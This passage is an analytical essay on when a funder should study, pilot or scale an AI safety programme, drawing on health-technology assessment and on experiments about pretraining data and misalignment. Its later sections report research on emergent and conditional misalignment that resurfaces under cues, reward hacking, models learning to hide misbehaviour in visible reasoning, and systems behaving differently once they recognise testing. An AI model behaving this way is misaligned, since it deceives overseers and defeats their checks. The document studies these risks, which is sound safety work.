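Waiting without studying is the worst choice in the table. It is worth three-quarters of 20, or 15 points, because the foundation would learn nothing during the year.

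The table also gives two option values. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is 15 points, the gain from studying during the wait rather than waiting idly. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 10 points, the gain from studying first rather than scaling at once, which is the best choice without a study. Fisher argued that the two concepts are formally equivalent, but his proof cancels terms that are equal only when the decision-maker would wait even without learning anything. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has not yet committed, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of postponing. The two figures differ by 5 points, the expected good the foundation loses by doing nothing for a year.

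Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The foundation loses 5 points by deferring and gains information worth 15, so it should wait unless it can count on being able to stop after scaling.

Being able to stop is a reason to scale early only for people who already expect the programme to do good. The sceptical board member, whose credence is 0.4, expects the first year to lose 5 points. She values studying first at 15 points and scaling while studying at 10, even if stopping is certain to work. She would agree to scale first only if the sign could not be found without real use, since 10 points is still better than abandoning the programme.

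### The cost of delay

The foundation loses 5 points if it delays without investigating. A pause in AI development also loses value if developers expect the work to do good and learn nothing in the meantime. Waiting for a study that cannot change the choice is no better. The programme's director, whose credence is 0.9, values immediate scaling at 80 points and would scale whatever the 80% test found, so he would lose 20 points by waiting a year for the result.

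Delay loses more of the programme's effect when less time is left. Many people in AI safety think that AI systems could become extremely powerful within a few years, a view known as short timelines. Suppose the programme would have the same effect each year until such systems arrive, and none that matters afterwards. Delaying it for a one-year study then loses a tenth of the total effect if ten years remain and half if two years remain.

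| Years left | Study first | Scale while studying, certain of being able to stop | Chance of stopping above which scaling while studying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 38 | 89% |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 24 | 32 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 0% |

With two years left, studying first is worth no more than scaling irrevocably, so short timelines weaken the case for holding a programme back. Testing is still worthwhile, because a foundation that scales now and is certain to be able to stop gains 10 points from running the test.

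However, the effect may not be spread evenly over time. Training against deception might matter most for the last and most capable models. If 90% of its effect fell in the second of two years, spending the first year on a study would lose only a tenth of the total. The foundation therefore needs to know both how many years are left and whether the results will arrive before the important ones begin.

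An opportunity may also disappear altogether. Suppose a laboratory is choosing the training methods for its next model and may refuse to change them afterwards. If the chance of losing the opportunity during the study is c, studying first is worth 30(1 − c) points, which is less than the 20 points from scaling irrevocably when c is more than one-third. Waiting is then partly irreversible too, so the foundation has to compare two choices that it may be unable to undo.

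How long a study takes also matters when choosing between studies. With four years left, studying first with the 80% test, which takes one year, is worth 30 points. A perfect test that took two years would also be worth 30, because the foundation would always make the right choice but only half of the effect would remain. A test that was right 95% of the time and took two years would be worth 27.5 points, less than the faster but less accurate 80% test.

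### Pilots and staged scaling

The foundation could also begin with a $2 million pilot, a fifth of the full programme, and test it for a year. The pilot is worth 1 point in the first year. If the result is unfavourable and the foundation fails to stop the pilot, the expected loss is 3 points instead of 15. The whole plan is therefore worth 30 + 1 − 3(1 − r), or 28 + 3r points.

When r is two-thirds, the pilot, the full programme and studying first are all worth 30 points. The full programme is best when r is higher, and studying first is best when r is lower. So a pilot is never the single best choice if the test is equally accurate at every size and a small programme is as hard to stop as a large one.

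In practice, a small programme is probably easier to stop because it has fewer staff and fewer laboratories depend on it. Suppose the foundation has a 90% chance of stopping the pilot and a 50% chance of stopping the full programme. The pilot is then worth 30.7 points, slightly more than studying first, and the full programme is worth 27.5.

A pilot has a larger advantage over studying first when it provides evidence the foundation could not get otherwise. If a test in the foundation's own offices were right only 70% of the time, studying first would be worth 22.5 points, while a pilot in real laboratories that raised accuracy to 80% would still be worth 30.7.

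However, a pilot may miss harms that appear only at full scale. Suppose the pilot still recognises 80% of good programmes but only 40% of harmful ones. Even if the foundation could always stop the programme, the pilot would be worth 19 points, less than scaling irrevocably at the start, because it would take a year and let through most of the harmful programmes. Before paying for a pilot, the foundation should list the ways the programme could do harm and identify which would show up at a fifth of the size. If most would appear only at larger sizes, it could scale in several steps and test at each, though every step that holds the programme back adds to the delay.

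### "Only in research"

Health agencies such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) face this choice when they decide whether a health service should pay for a new treatment whose benefits are uncertain. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes four possible decisions. An agency can approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while researchers continue to study it ("approval with research"), or fund it only for patients in a suitable study ("only in research").

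They reach one of the four through seven questions:

1. Does the agency expect the treatment to be cost-effective?
2. Would approval involve significant costs that the agency could never recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could researchers do it if the agency approved the treatment (or, for a treatment that seems not to be cost-effective, if the agency did not)?
5. Will other uncertainties, such as future prices, resolve with time?
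6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than what approval would sacrifice?

A treatment is cost-effective if it produces more health than the next-best use of the same money elsewhere in the health system. Under this scheme, an agency may withhold a treatment that it expects to be cost-effective. Approval can make the necessary research impossible, because doctors come to think it unethical to randomly assign patients to go without the treatment, and the manufacturer no longer has much reason to pay for a trial. Approval may also commit money that the agency cannot recover, such as the price of long-lived equipment. An agency may also approve a treatment that it expects not to be cost-effective if only widespread use can provide valuable evidence, which was the sceptical board member's reason for agreeing to scale first.

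Most new treatments cost more at first than they return in health, and they make up the loss over years. That initial loss should affect the decision only if patients can wait. Someone with a long-term illness can start treatment after the results arrive, so withholding it until then avoids the loss, but someone with an acute illness needs a decision now.

In *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) used the seven questions to work out what an analyst should have advised on a decision NICE made in 2004. NICE had recommended up to 12 months of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with aspirin for patients with certain acute heart conditions, and had called for research into how long the treatment should last. On average, 12 months of clopidogrel gave each patient an extra 0.06 years of healthy life for an extra £625. That is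 less than £11,000 per year of healthy life, and the researchers assumed that the health service could buy a year elsewhere for £20,000. Courses of one, three or six months were cheaper, and six months was nearly as good value, so a trial comparing them might have improved later patients' treatment. But such a trial was unlikely to be possible once every patient was entitled to 12 months.

The researchers also considered enhanced external counterpulsation, a non-surgical treatment for long-term chest pain that needs special equipment. NICE never appraised it, so this case is hypothetical. Its benefits took 14 years to outweigh its costs for a typical patient. The table shows the expected gain or loss in years of healthy life, across all patients, from each decision compared with approving the treatment immediately.

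| Decision | Clopidogrel, results in 2 years | Clopidogrel, results in 7 years | Counterpulsation, results in 3 years | Counterpulsation, results in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in research | +1,293 | −4,700 | +6,191 | +2,607 |
| Approval with research, if feasible | +2,808 | +175 | +2,577 | +1,029 |
| Reject | −8,527 | −8,527 | −1,405 | −1,405 |

For clopidogrel, the researchers estimated that paying for the drug only in research would have been better than approving it if the trial reported within three years. If it took longer, patients who went without the drug would have lost more than later patients gained. They also estimated that neither a one-year trial with only a 50% chance of being completed nor a four-year trial that was certain to finish would have justified withholding the drug. They concluded that approval was probably right, in part because their method tends to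 overstate the value of research.

Even if a trial could have gone ahead after approval, paying for counterpulsation only in research was better than approving it, because the health service could avoid buying equipment it might not need. This held as long as the trial reported within about nine years. Following patients for four years instead of one would have produced better evidence, but the extra evidence was worth less than the time lost.

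Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, distinguish three choices for a treatment that looks worthwhile but whose value is uncertain: adopt it without a trial, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. HTA is health technology assessment, which agencies like NICE carry out. The 2008 follow-up, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment*, shows that the option value of delay equals the value of the evidence from the trial. If adoption is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one when the value of that evidence exceeds the cost of the trial, including the health that patients lose by going without the treatment.

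### Whether a programme can be stopped

The foundation should scale an intervention while studying it only if it is likely to be able to stop. People in AI safety disagree about how likely that is. One forum author, considering whether safety research might hasten the release of unsafe AI, argued that option value favours continuing such research even if its worth is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because it can be very hard to stop something once people are paid to do it, especially if impartial outsiders cannot easily judge the work.

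The two claims concern different probabilities. If a programme that the foundation does not fund now may be impossible to start later, for example because its staff will have taken other jobs, studying first is worth 30s points, where s is the probability that the programme can still start after the study. Scaling while studying is still worth 20 + 15r. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.6, as the forum author might suppose, scaling while studying is worth 33.5 points and studying first is worth 18. If r is 0.3 and s is 1, as the reader might suppose, the figures are 24.5 and 30. Neither of them offered data, and the answer probably varies by programme.

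NICE's experience gives the reader some support. Claxton and colleagues' 2011 report considered whether NICE could approve a treatment on condition that the manufacturer did further research, and withdraw approval if the research didn't happen. They found that the threat of withdrawal was not credible, because without the research NICE would have the same evidence as when it approved the treatment, and patients could fairly ask why they were losing it. Unlike NICE, the foundation would be stopping after an unfavourable result, which gives it a reason to stop. But the case also suggests that the foundation might never see an unfavourable result, because people whose funding depends on a programme have little reason to finish a test that might end it. If the money for scaling depends on a finished test, the staff have a reason to complete it, as manufacturers do when an agency pays for their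 treatment only in research.

Stopping a programme may also be costly. A health agency that withdraws a treatment has to change clinical guidelines and move patients to other treatments. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for health economists, counts these costs as reasons to fund a treatment only within research. Eckermann and Willan show that the cost of reversal reduces the value of adopting a treatment during a trial, because the agency gains less from each reversal and fewer trial results make reversal worthwhile.

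For the foundation, an unfavourable result gives the programme's later years an expected value of about −34 points. If winding it down loses 10 points, stopping is 24 points better than continuing, and scaling while studying is worth 35 − 0.44 × 10 = 30.6 points. If winding down loses more than about 11 points, studying first becomes the better choice. If it loses more than 34, the foundation would not stop the programme even after an unfavourable result, so the test would be useless.

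The foundation can plan a programme so that it is easier to reverse. It can make a two-year grant, which ends unless somebody renews it, instead of an open-ended grant that it would have to cancel. Some parts of a programme are much harder to reverse than others. The foundation can stop paying its engineers but can't undo the publication of a method, so it could hire the engineers now and keep the method private until the test is finished.

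### How far the health comparison applies to AI safety

Two of the health agencies' questions are just as useful to the foundation. The first is whether scaling would make the research impossible. If every laboratory adopted the training against deception, there might be no comparable models without it to serve as a control group. The foundation would then have lost its best chance of learning the sign, even if scaling were easy to reverse.

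The decision also depends on whether the people or systems the programme is meant to help can wait. A laboratory about to release a model is like a patient with an acute illness, because the foundation's training can affect that model only if the laboratory uses it now. A method intended for models several years away is more like a treatment for a long-term illness, so the foundation can postpone it until the evidence is available.

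The comparison also fails because NICE's decision largely determines whether patients in the health service receive a treatment, while the foundation controls only its own money. If a laboratory copies the training method or another funder pays for the programme, the foundation's decision to study first will not hold the programme back, and the results will be valuable only if that laboratory or funder takes them into account.

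A clinical trial also confines most of the risk to its participants. If clopidogrel had harmed patients in a trial, doctors could have stopped prescribing it without leaving later patients worse off. If an AI safety programme led a rival laboratory to speed up work on its next model, ending the programme would not slow the rival down.

The clopidogrel researchers had measured deaths, estimates of how many people would fall ill each year, and the drug's patent expiry date. The foundation has no comparable evidence for its assumption that a quarter of the programme's effect falls in the first year, or for its estimate of r. It can still work out how wrong those guesses would have to be to change its decision. If r is 0.5, for example, studying first remains the best choice as long as less than a third of the effect falls in the first year.

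## Experiments on whether a safety technique helps or harms

The foundation has had to guess how likely its programme is to do harm. For some AI safety techniques, researchers have run experiments instead. They train several models that differ only in the technique, then compare how the models behave. Some techniques had a different sign from the one most people would have expected, or a sign that changed with the stage of training or the amount of the technique used.

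Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing. In post-training, developers teach the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A technique can look harmful before post-training and helpful after it, so a test's result can depend on when researchers run it.

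### Filtering toxic text

Developers commonly remove insults, hate speech and other toxic text from pretraining data, expecting this to make the model less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does so after post-training. They suspected that a model pretrained on little toxic text forms an internal representation of toxicity that is mixed up with other concepts, which would make the toxicity hard to suppress without damaging the model's other abilities.

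Researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Every copy received the same amount of clean text from a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. To measure toxicity, they gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections and used an automatic rater to score the responses from 0 to 100.

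The table shows scores on ToxiGen, one of the collections, where lower scores mean less toxic text. "Preference training" teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. "Steering" shifts the model's internal activity, as the model writes, away from a direction associated with toxicity.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
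| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, so filtering had the expected sign. With each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. It was also harder to attack. Under strong steering, an automated method of finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests, against 46% for the clean model.

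Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Weak steering did slight and nearly equal damage to both. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model under weak steering was less toxic and less damaged than the clean model under strong steering. On the other collection of prompts, the 4chan model's advantage under weak steering was smaller, with scores of 20.1 and 24.8.

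The researchers also found some support for their explanation. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one.

This kind of filtering may therefore do harm if the developer will post-train the model, but it may still help if the developer plans to publish the base model for anyone to use. The experiment used a very small model, one extreme source of toxic text and one automatic rater. It also added concentrated 4chan posts to clean text, which differs from leaving ordinary web pages unfiltered. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount of toxic text by testing, and they leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of text that developers usually exclude, such as dishonest text.

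### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, including science fiction, news and AI safety research. Some researchers fear that a model trained on it will learn that AI systems behave this way and do the same. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions. If they are right, AI safety researchers do some harm whenever they publish a vivid account of how an AI might turn against its developers.

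In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this fear. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing more than 9% of the pretraining data. Others trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well. Some additional versions received the synthetic documents only late in pretraining. All the models then went through the same post-training.

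Each test question put the model in a scenario and offered two actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on 2,671 questions based on articles about AI risk.

| Change to the pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
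| None | 45% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 9% of pretraining | 67% | 45% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 1% | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added in the last 1% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the feared effect appeared, but it was modest when the documents were included throughout pretraining. It didn't carry over to 1,503 further questions based on textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents. On those questions, the model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time with or without the documents.

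After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining did better than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But similar documents made the final model worse when they came late. Tice and colleagues can't fully explain the pattern. When a model read such documents throughout, its misalignment rate fell sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, although the proportion of documents about bad behaviour had not changed.

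Filtering out discussion of AI looks good or bad depending on the baseline. It lowered the final rate by about 4 percentage points compared with doing nothing, but left the rate about 18 points higher than adding documents about well-behaved AI did. According to this test, a laboratory that spent its effort on filtering instead of adding those documents would have done worse.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the questions, but the ones about good behaviour also helped on the textbook questions. Adding synthetic documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Stories about friendly AI characters didn't help. The models were too weak to carry out complicated plans, so the researchers measured which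 action a model would choose, not what it would do if it could act.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether safety researchers should write less about dangerous AI. The filter removed most discussion of AI, not only safety research, so nobody knows how much of its small benefit came from removing the safety research.

### Training that hides misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It worries developers because any large training set may contain some bad examples.

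To remedy this, researchers have proposed diluting the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as allowed or requested for that task. This should make the model less likely to learn to behave badly in general. Developers leave the instruction out once training is over.

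As expected, these remedies reduce misbehaviour on standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) checked whether the misbehaviour was gone or only hidden. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the models general questions such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

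Then the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. The formatting instruction was unrelated to the questions, but it resembled the data that had trained the models to give misaligned answers.

A second dataset contained recipes in which only the fish dishes, and all of them, had a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

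Training on good examples afterwards had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. After inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour returned when models were given the instruction from training, harmless instructions of a similar form, or even instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

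Anthropic published a related study in November 2025 on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that a model could still misbehave in some contexts after ordinary safety training based on human feedback. They add that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models. Dubiński and colleagues still found some hidden misbehaviour when they tested conditions closer to that training, although their experiments were small and artificial.

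Later work found the same problem when developers inoculate earlier in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that marks bad examples with an invented word near the end of pretraining. Every cue that contained the word raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the invented word with an English synonym often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

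Researchers have also made some progress on predicting which prompts will bring the behaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does. Developers might use it to choose which prompts to test instead of guessing the cue.

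The remedies may still have a positive sign. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedies often removed misbehaviour in ordinary use and lowered its rate when the cues were present. They would do harm if false confidence led a laboratory to release a treated model that it would otherwise have withheld. If the laboratory would have released the model anyway, the remedy probably made the release safer.

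### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Tests like these measure proxies, which stand in for the harm researchers care about. A proxy can mislead when a treatment also affects the outcome in a way the proxy doesn't measure. The best-known example comes from cardiology.

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, causing extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors thought these dangerous because an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. So it seemed that drugs that suppressed extra beats would save lives.

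The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that the trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier. Researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after patients had been in it for an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms were 3.6 times as frequent, with an interval of 1.7 to 7.9.

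According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended. Abnormal rhythms and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common as on placebo, but they were more often fatal. A successor trial tested a third drug, moricizine, and ended early in 1992 because it too was associated with more deaths.

A smaller trial had already shown signs of harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how researchers gave 48 patients the drug lorcainide and 47 a placebo after suspected heart attacks. By the sixth week, nine patients on the drug had died and one on placebo. Severe rhythm disturbances appeared in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients whose heart rhythms the researchers could still record, and in 13 of the 34 placebo patients. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective treatment for abnormal rhythms, but noted that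 they had not designed the study to measure survival. The recordings could not include anyone who had died, so the proxy left out the patients the drug might have harmed most.

Correlations show how a chain of reasoning like the cardiologists' can fail. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Let a be the correlation between using a treatment and an improvement in the proxy, and b the correlation between an improvement in the proxy and a better outcome, both positive and both in the same population. The correlation between the treatment and the outcome can then be as low as

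ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This minimum is above 0 only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If both correlations are 0.8, the treatment's correlation with better outcomes must be at least 0.28. If both are 0.7, it could be as low as −0.02, and if both are 0.5, as low as −0.5. Two fairly strong correlations are therefore not enough to establish the sign, and even a proven correlation may not be causal.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors also drew too much from the trial, avoiding flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. An intervention's sign in one population, whether negative or positive, is weak evidence about its sign in another. Trials have also shown unexpected benefits. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* gives the example of beta-blockers, which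 came into wide use for heart failure after such findings. According to the paper, trials that count outcomes such as deaths are valuable because they don't rely on proxies.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A laboratory may say a technique made its model safer because the model's score on a safety benchmark went up, but the score may have gone up because the model became more capable. If safety work can do harm by making models more capable, that harm could be counted as a safety improvement.

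In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

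| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

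Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. On others, more capable models were less safe. The researchers concluded that verbal arguments about what a benchmark measures are unreliable, and that designers of new benchmarks should report how strongly scores correlate with general capability.

Even tests of the same kind of ability agree only moderately. In the same study, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. By the formula above, two links with that correlation would not guarantee a positive effect.

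Later studies have found different relationships between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer over long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. Its safety rate excludes tasks the agent failed to carry out, so it doesn't measure how reliably agents finish tasks.

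*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares successive or larger models from the same companies. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average harm score, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm score. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence of what a developer's improvements do than comparisons between companies, but two families are a small sample.

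Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models in the same order. The rankings from safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, perhaps partly because a word such as "bias" covers several different things. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test for social bias, seemed mislabelled, because it followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found that one part of BBQ tracked general capability, and had criticised developers for reporting it as a measure of safety. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

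A flawed scoring rule can also reward a model that exercises no safety judgement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A foundation that ranked techniques by this score could fund one that makes models label everything unsafe.

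These studies compare different models, which also differ in size, data and training, rather than testing a safety technique. A laboratory can test a technique by applying it to one of two identical models and comparing their capability and safety. Li and colleagues and Tice and colleagues did this, and their comparisons are better evidence of whether a technique helps or harms than any leaderboard.

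### When the sign changes with scale

A result from a small test can have the wrong sign for a large programme. Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment shows how this can happen as a dose increases. After preference training, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan data to 33.9 with 5% and 27.5 with 10%. A straight line through these scores would predict about 16 with 20%, but the actual score was 29.3, worse than with 10%. Adding 4chan data was still better than adding none, but beyond about 15% each further addition raised the score.

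Insecure code produced a curve that bent the opposite way. On some of Dubiński and colleagues' questions, misbehaviour with the formatting cue was highest when bad examples made up a middling share of the data, and fell at higher shares. The average over all the questions rose steadily, so it did not show these declines.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for misbehaviour in its visible reasoning can improve its conduct when the training pressure is low, but can teach it to hide the misbehaviour when the pressure is high.

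The number of models in a study can also change the apparent sign. Wang and colleagues first examined seven models and found that those better at refusing harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless records as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64. This suggested that safety training makes models overcautious. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The 18-model result was also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company was left out.

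Model size is the hardest gap to close. Li and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters and Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion, both well behind the best models of their time. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size, which would make their results matter more for large models. But laboratories now use far more extensive post-training, which might erase that influence. Nobody has repeated either experiment at the size of a leading commercial model, so the sign at that size can only be extrapolated.

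The foundation can look for signs of a reversal by testing its programme at more than one size. Suppose the programme does 14 points of good for every $1 million, but also harm that grows with the square of its size, so that at x million dollars the net effect is 14x − 2x². The net effect is then 20 points of good at $2 million, zero at $7 million and 60 points of harm at $10 million. A single $2 million pilot would suggest a large benefit at full scale.

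A second pilot at $1 million would have shown 12 points of good. Doubling the size added only 8 points instead of another 12, which is evidence that the benefit is levelling off. If the foundation knew the shape of the curve, it could calculate the reversal at $7 million from these two results. But the shortfall is only 4 points, and an error of a few points in either pilot would hide it. Two small pilots also can't reveal a harm that begins suddenly at a certain size, such as when a cue that triggers hidden misbehaviour first appears among millions of users.

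### Why researchers could answer these questions

The tests were cheap compared with the decisions they informed. Each of Li and colleagues' 12 training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. At the $1.75 per processor-hour that Tice and colleagues assume for their own work, all 12 would have cost at most about $4,000. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models in full at about $35,000, so ten would cost about $350,000. If the foundation's $10 million would otherwise do 30 points of good as security grants, spending that much on experiments would give up about one point. The foundation valued perfect knowledge of whether its training taught models to hide deception at 25 points, so even an experiment that gave a much less certain answer could be worth running.

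The results also came soon enough to use. A laboratory could get them in days or weeks and apply them to its next model. The heart trial took longer, but doctors were still prescribing the drugs when its results came out, and more patients would have died with each month of delay. Researchers could also count deaths directly, and enough occurred within ten months. AI researchers can't count the catastrophes their techniques are meant to prevent, so they have to choose proxies carefully and test them under conditions that might expose hidden misbehaviour.

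The answers could also change people's decisions. Doctors could stop prescribing the drugs. Developers decide for every new model what text to filter, which documents to add and whether a clean test result is enough for release, and they could decide differently if the evidence pointed the other way. The experiments could inform those choices because researchers could train one model with the technique and one without it. Researchers have no such comparison for a whole industry, where competitors and governments may react to a safety technique once laboratories adopt it.

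## Interventions whose sign depends on how others respond

Some interventions work mainly through the reactions of companies, governments or people choosing careers, and no single experiment can show whether they help. Researchers can still divide the causal chain from such an intervention to its outcome into links and check them one at a time. A link is worth checking if the result would arrive before the decision to scale and could change it.

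### Alignment research that makes products usable

Companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. Customers would not buy a cleaning robot that occasionally injured a child, so research that stopped the injuries would also make the robot saleable.

Fixing a system's visible faults can remove a company's reasons for not releasing it, as Wei Dai's argument about legible problems implies. The company's leaders would bear only a tiny share of the loss from a global catastrophe, so they may accept more risk than is good for the world. If research lowers the risk to just under the level they accept, they may release a system that does far more harm than good in expectation.

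Let r be the probability that a company releases a system, and k the probability that the system then causes a catastrophe. The total risk is r × k. Research of this kind tends to raise r and lower k, so it reduces the total only if k shrinks by a larger factor than r grows. Suppose it doubles r from 40% to 80%. If it cuts k from 10% to 9%, the total rises from 4% to 7.2%, but if it cuts k to 3%, the total falls to 2.4%.

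How far research lowers k depends on how AI systems fail. A system might behave well until it gains some new ability, such as recognising when its developers are testing it, and then behave very differently. Research on weaker systems would remove their visible faults but do little to prevent this later failure. The problem might also need far more research than anyone will do. In either case, extra research would barely lower k while making release more likely.

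If failures get worse gradually as systems become more capable, mild versions appear in products before severe ones. Each safety improvement then reduces the harm somewhat, and developers can learn from the remaining faults what to fix next.

The effect also depends on whether the company would have done the research anyway. A company has strong reasons to stop its own chatbot from making racist remarks, so outside money for that work mostly changes when it happens. Companies have less reason to fund theoretical work that any competitor could use, so outside money is more likely to produce research that wouldn't otherwise happen, whether that research helps or harms.

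| Link | What someone could measure | How soon | Result that would count against funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research removes visible faults | Failure rates in models trained with and without it | Weeks | No improvement |
| Companies release more readily because of it | Release decisions and written release standards before and after adoption | Months | Companies release models they would have held back, with little drop in k |
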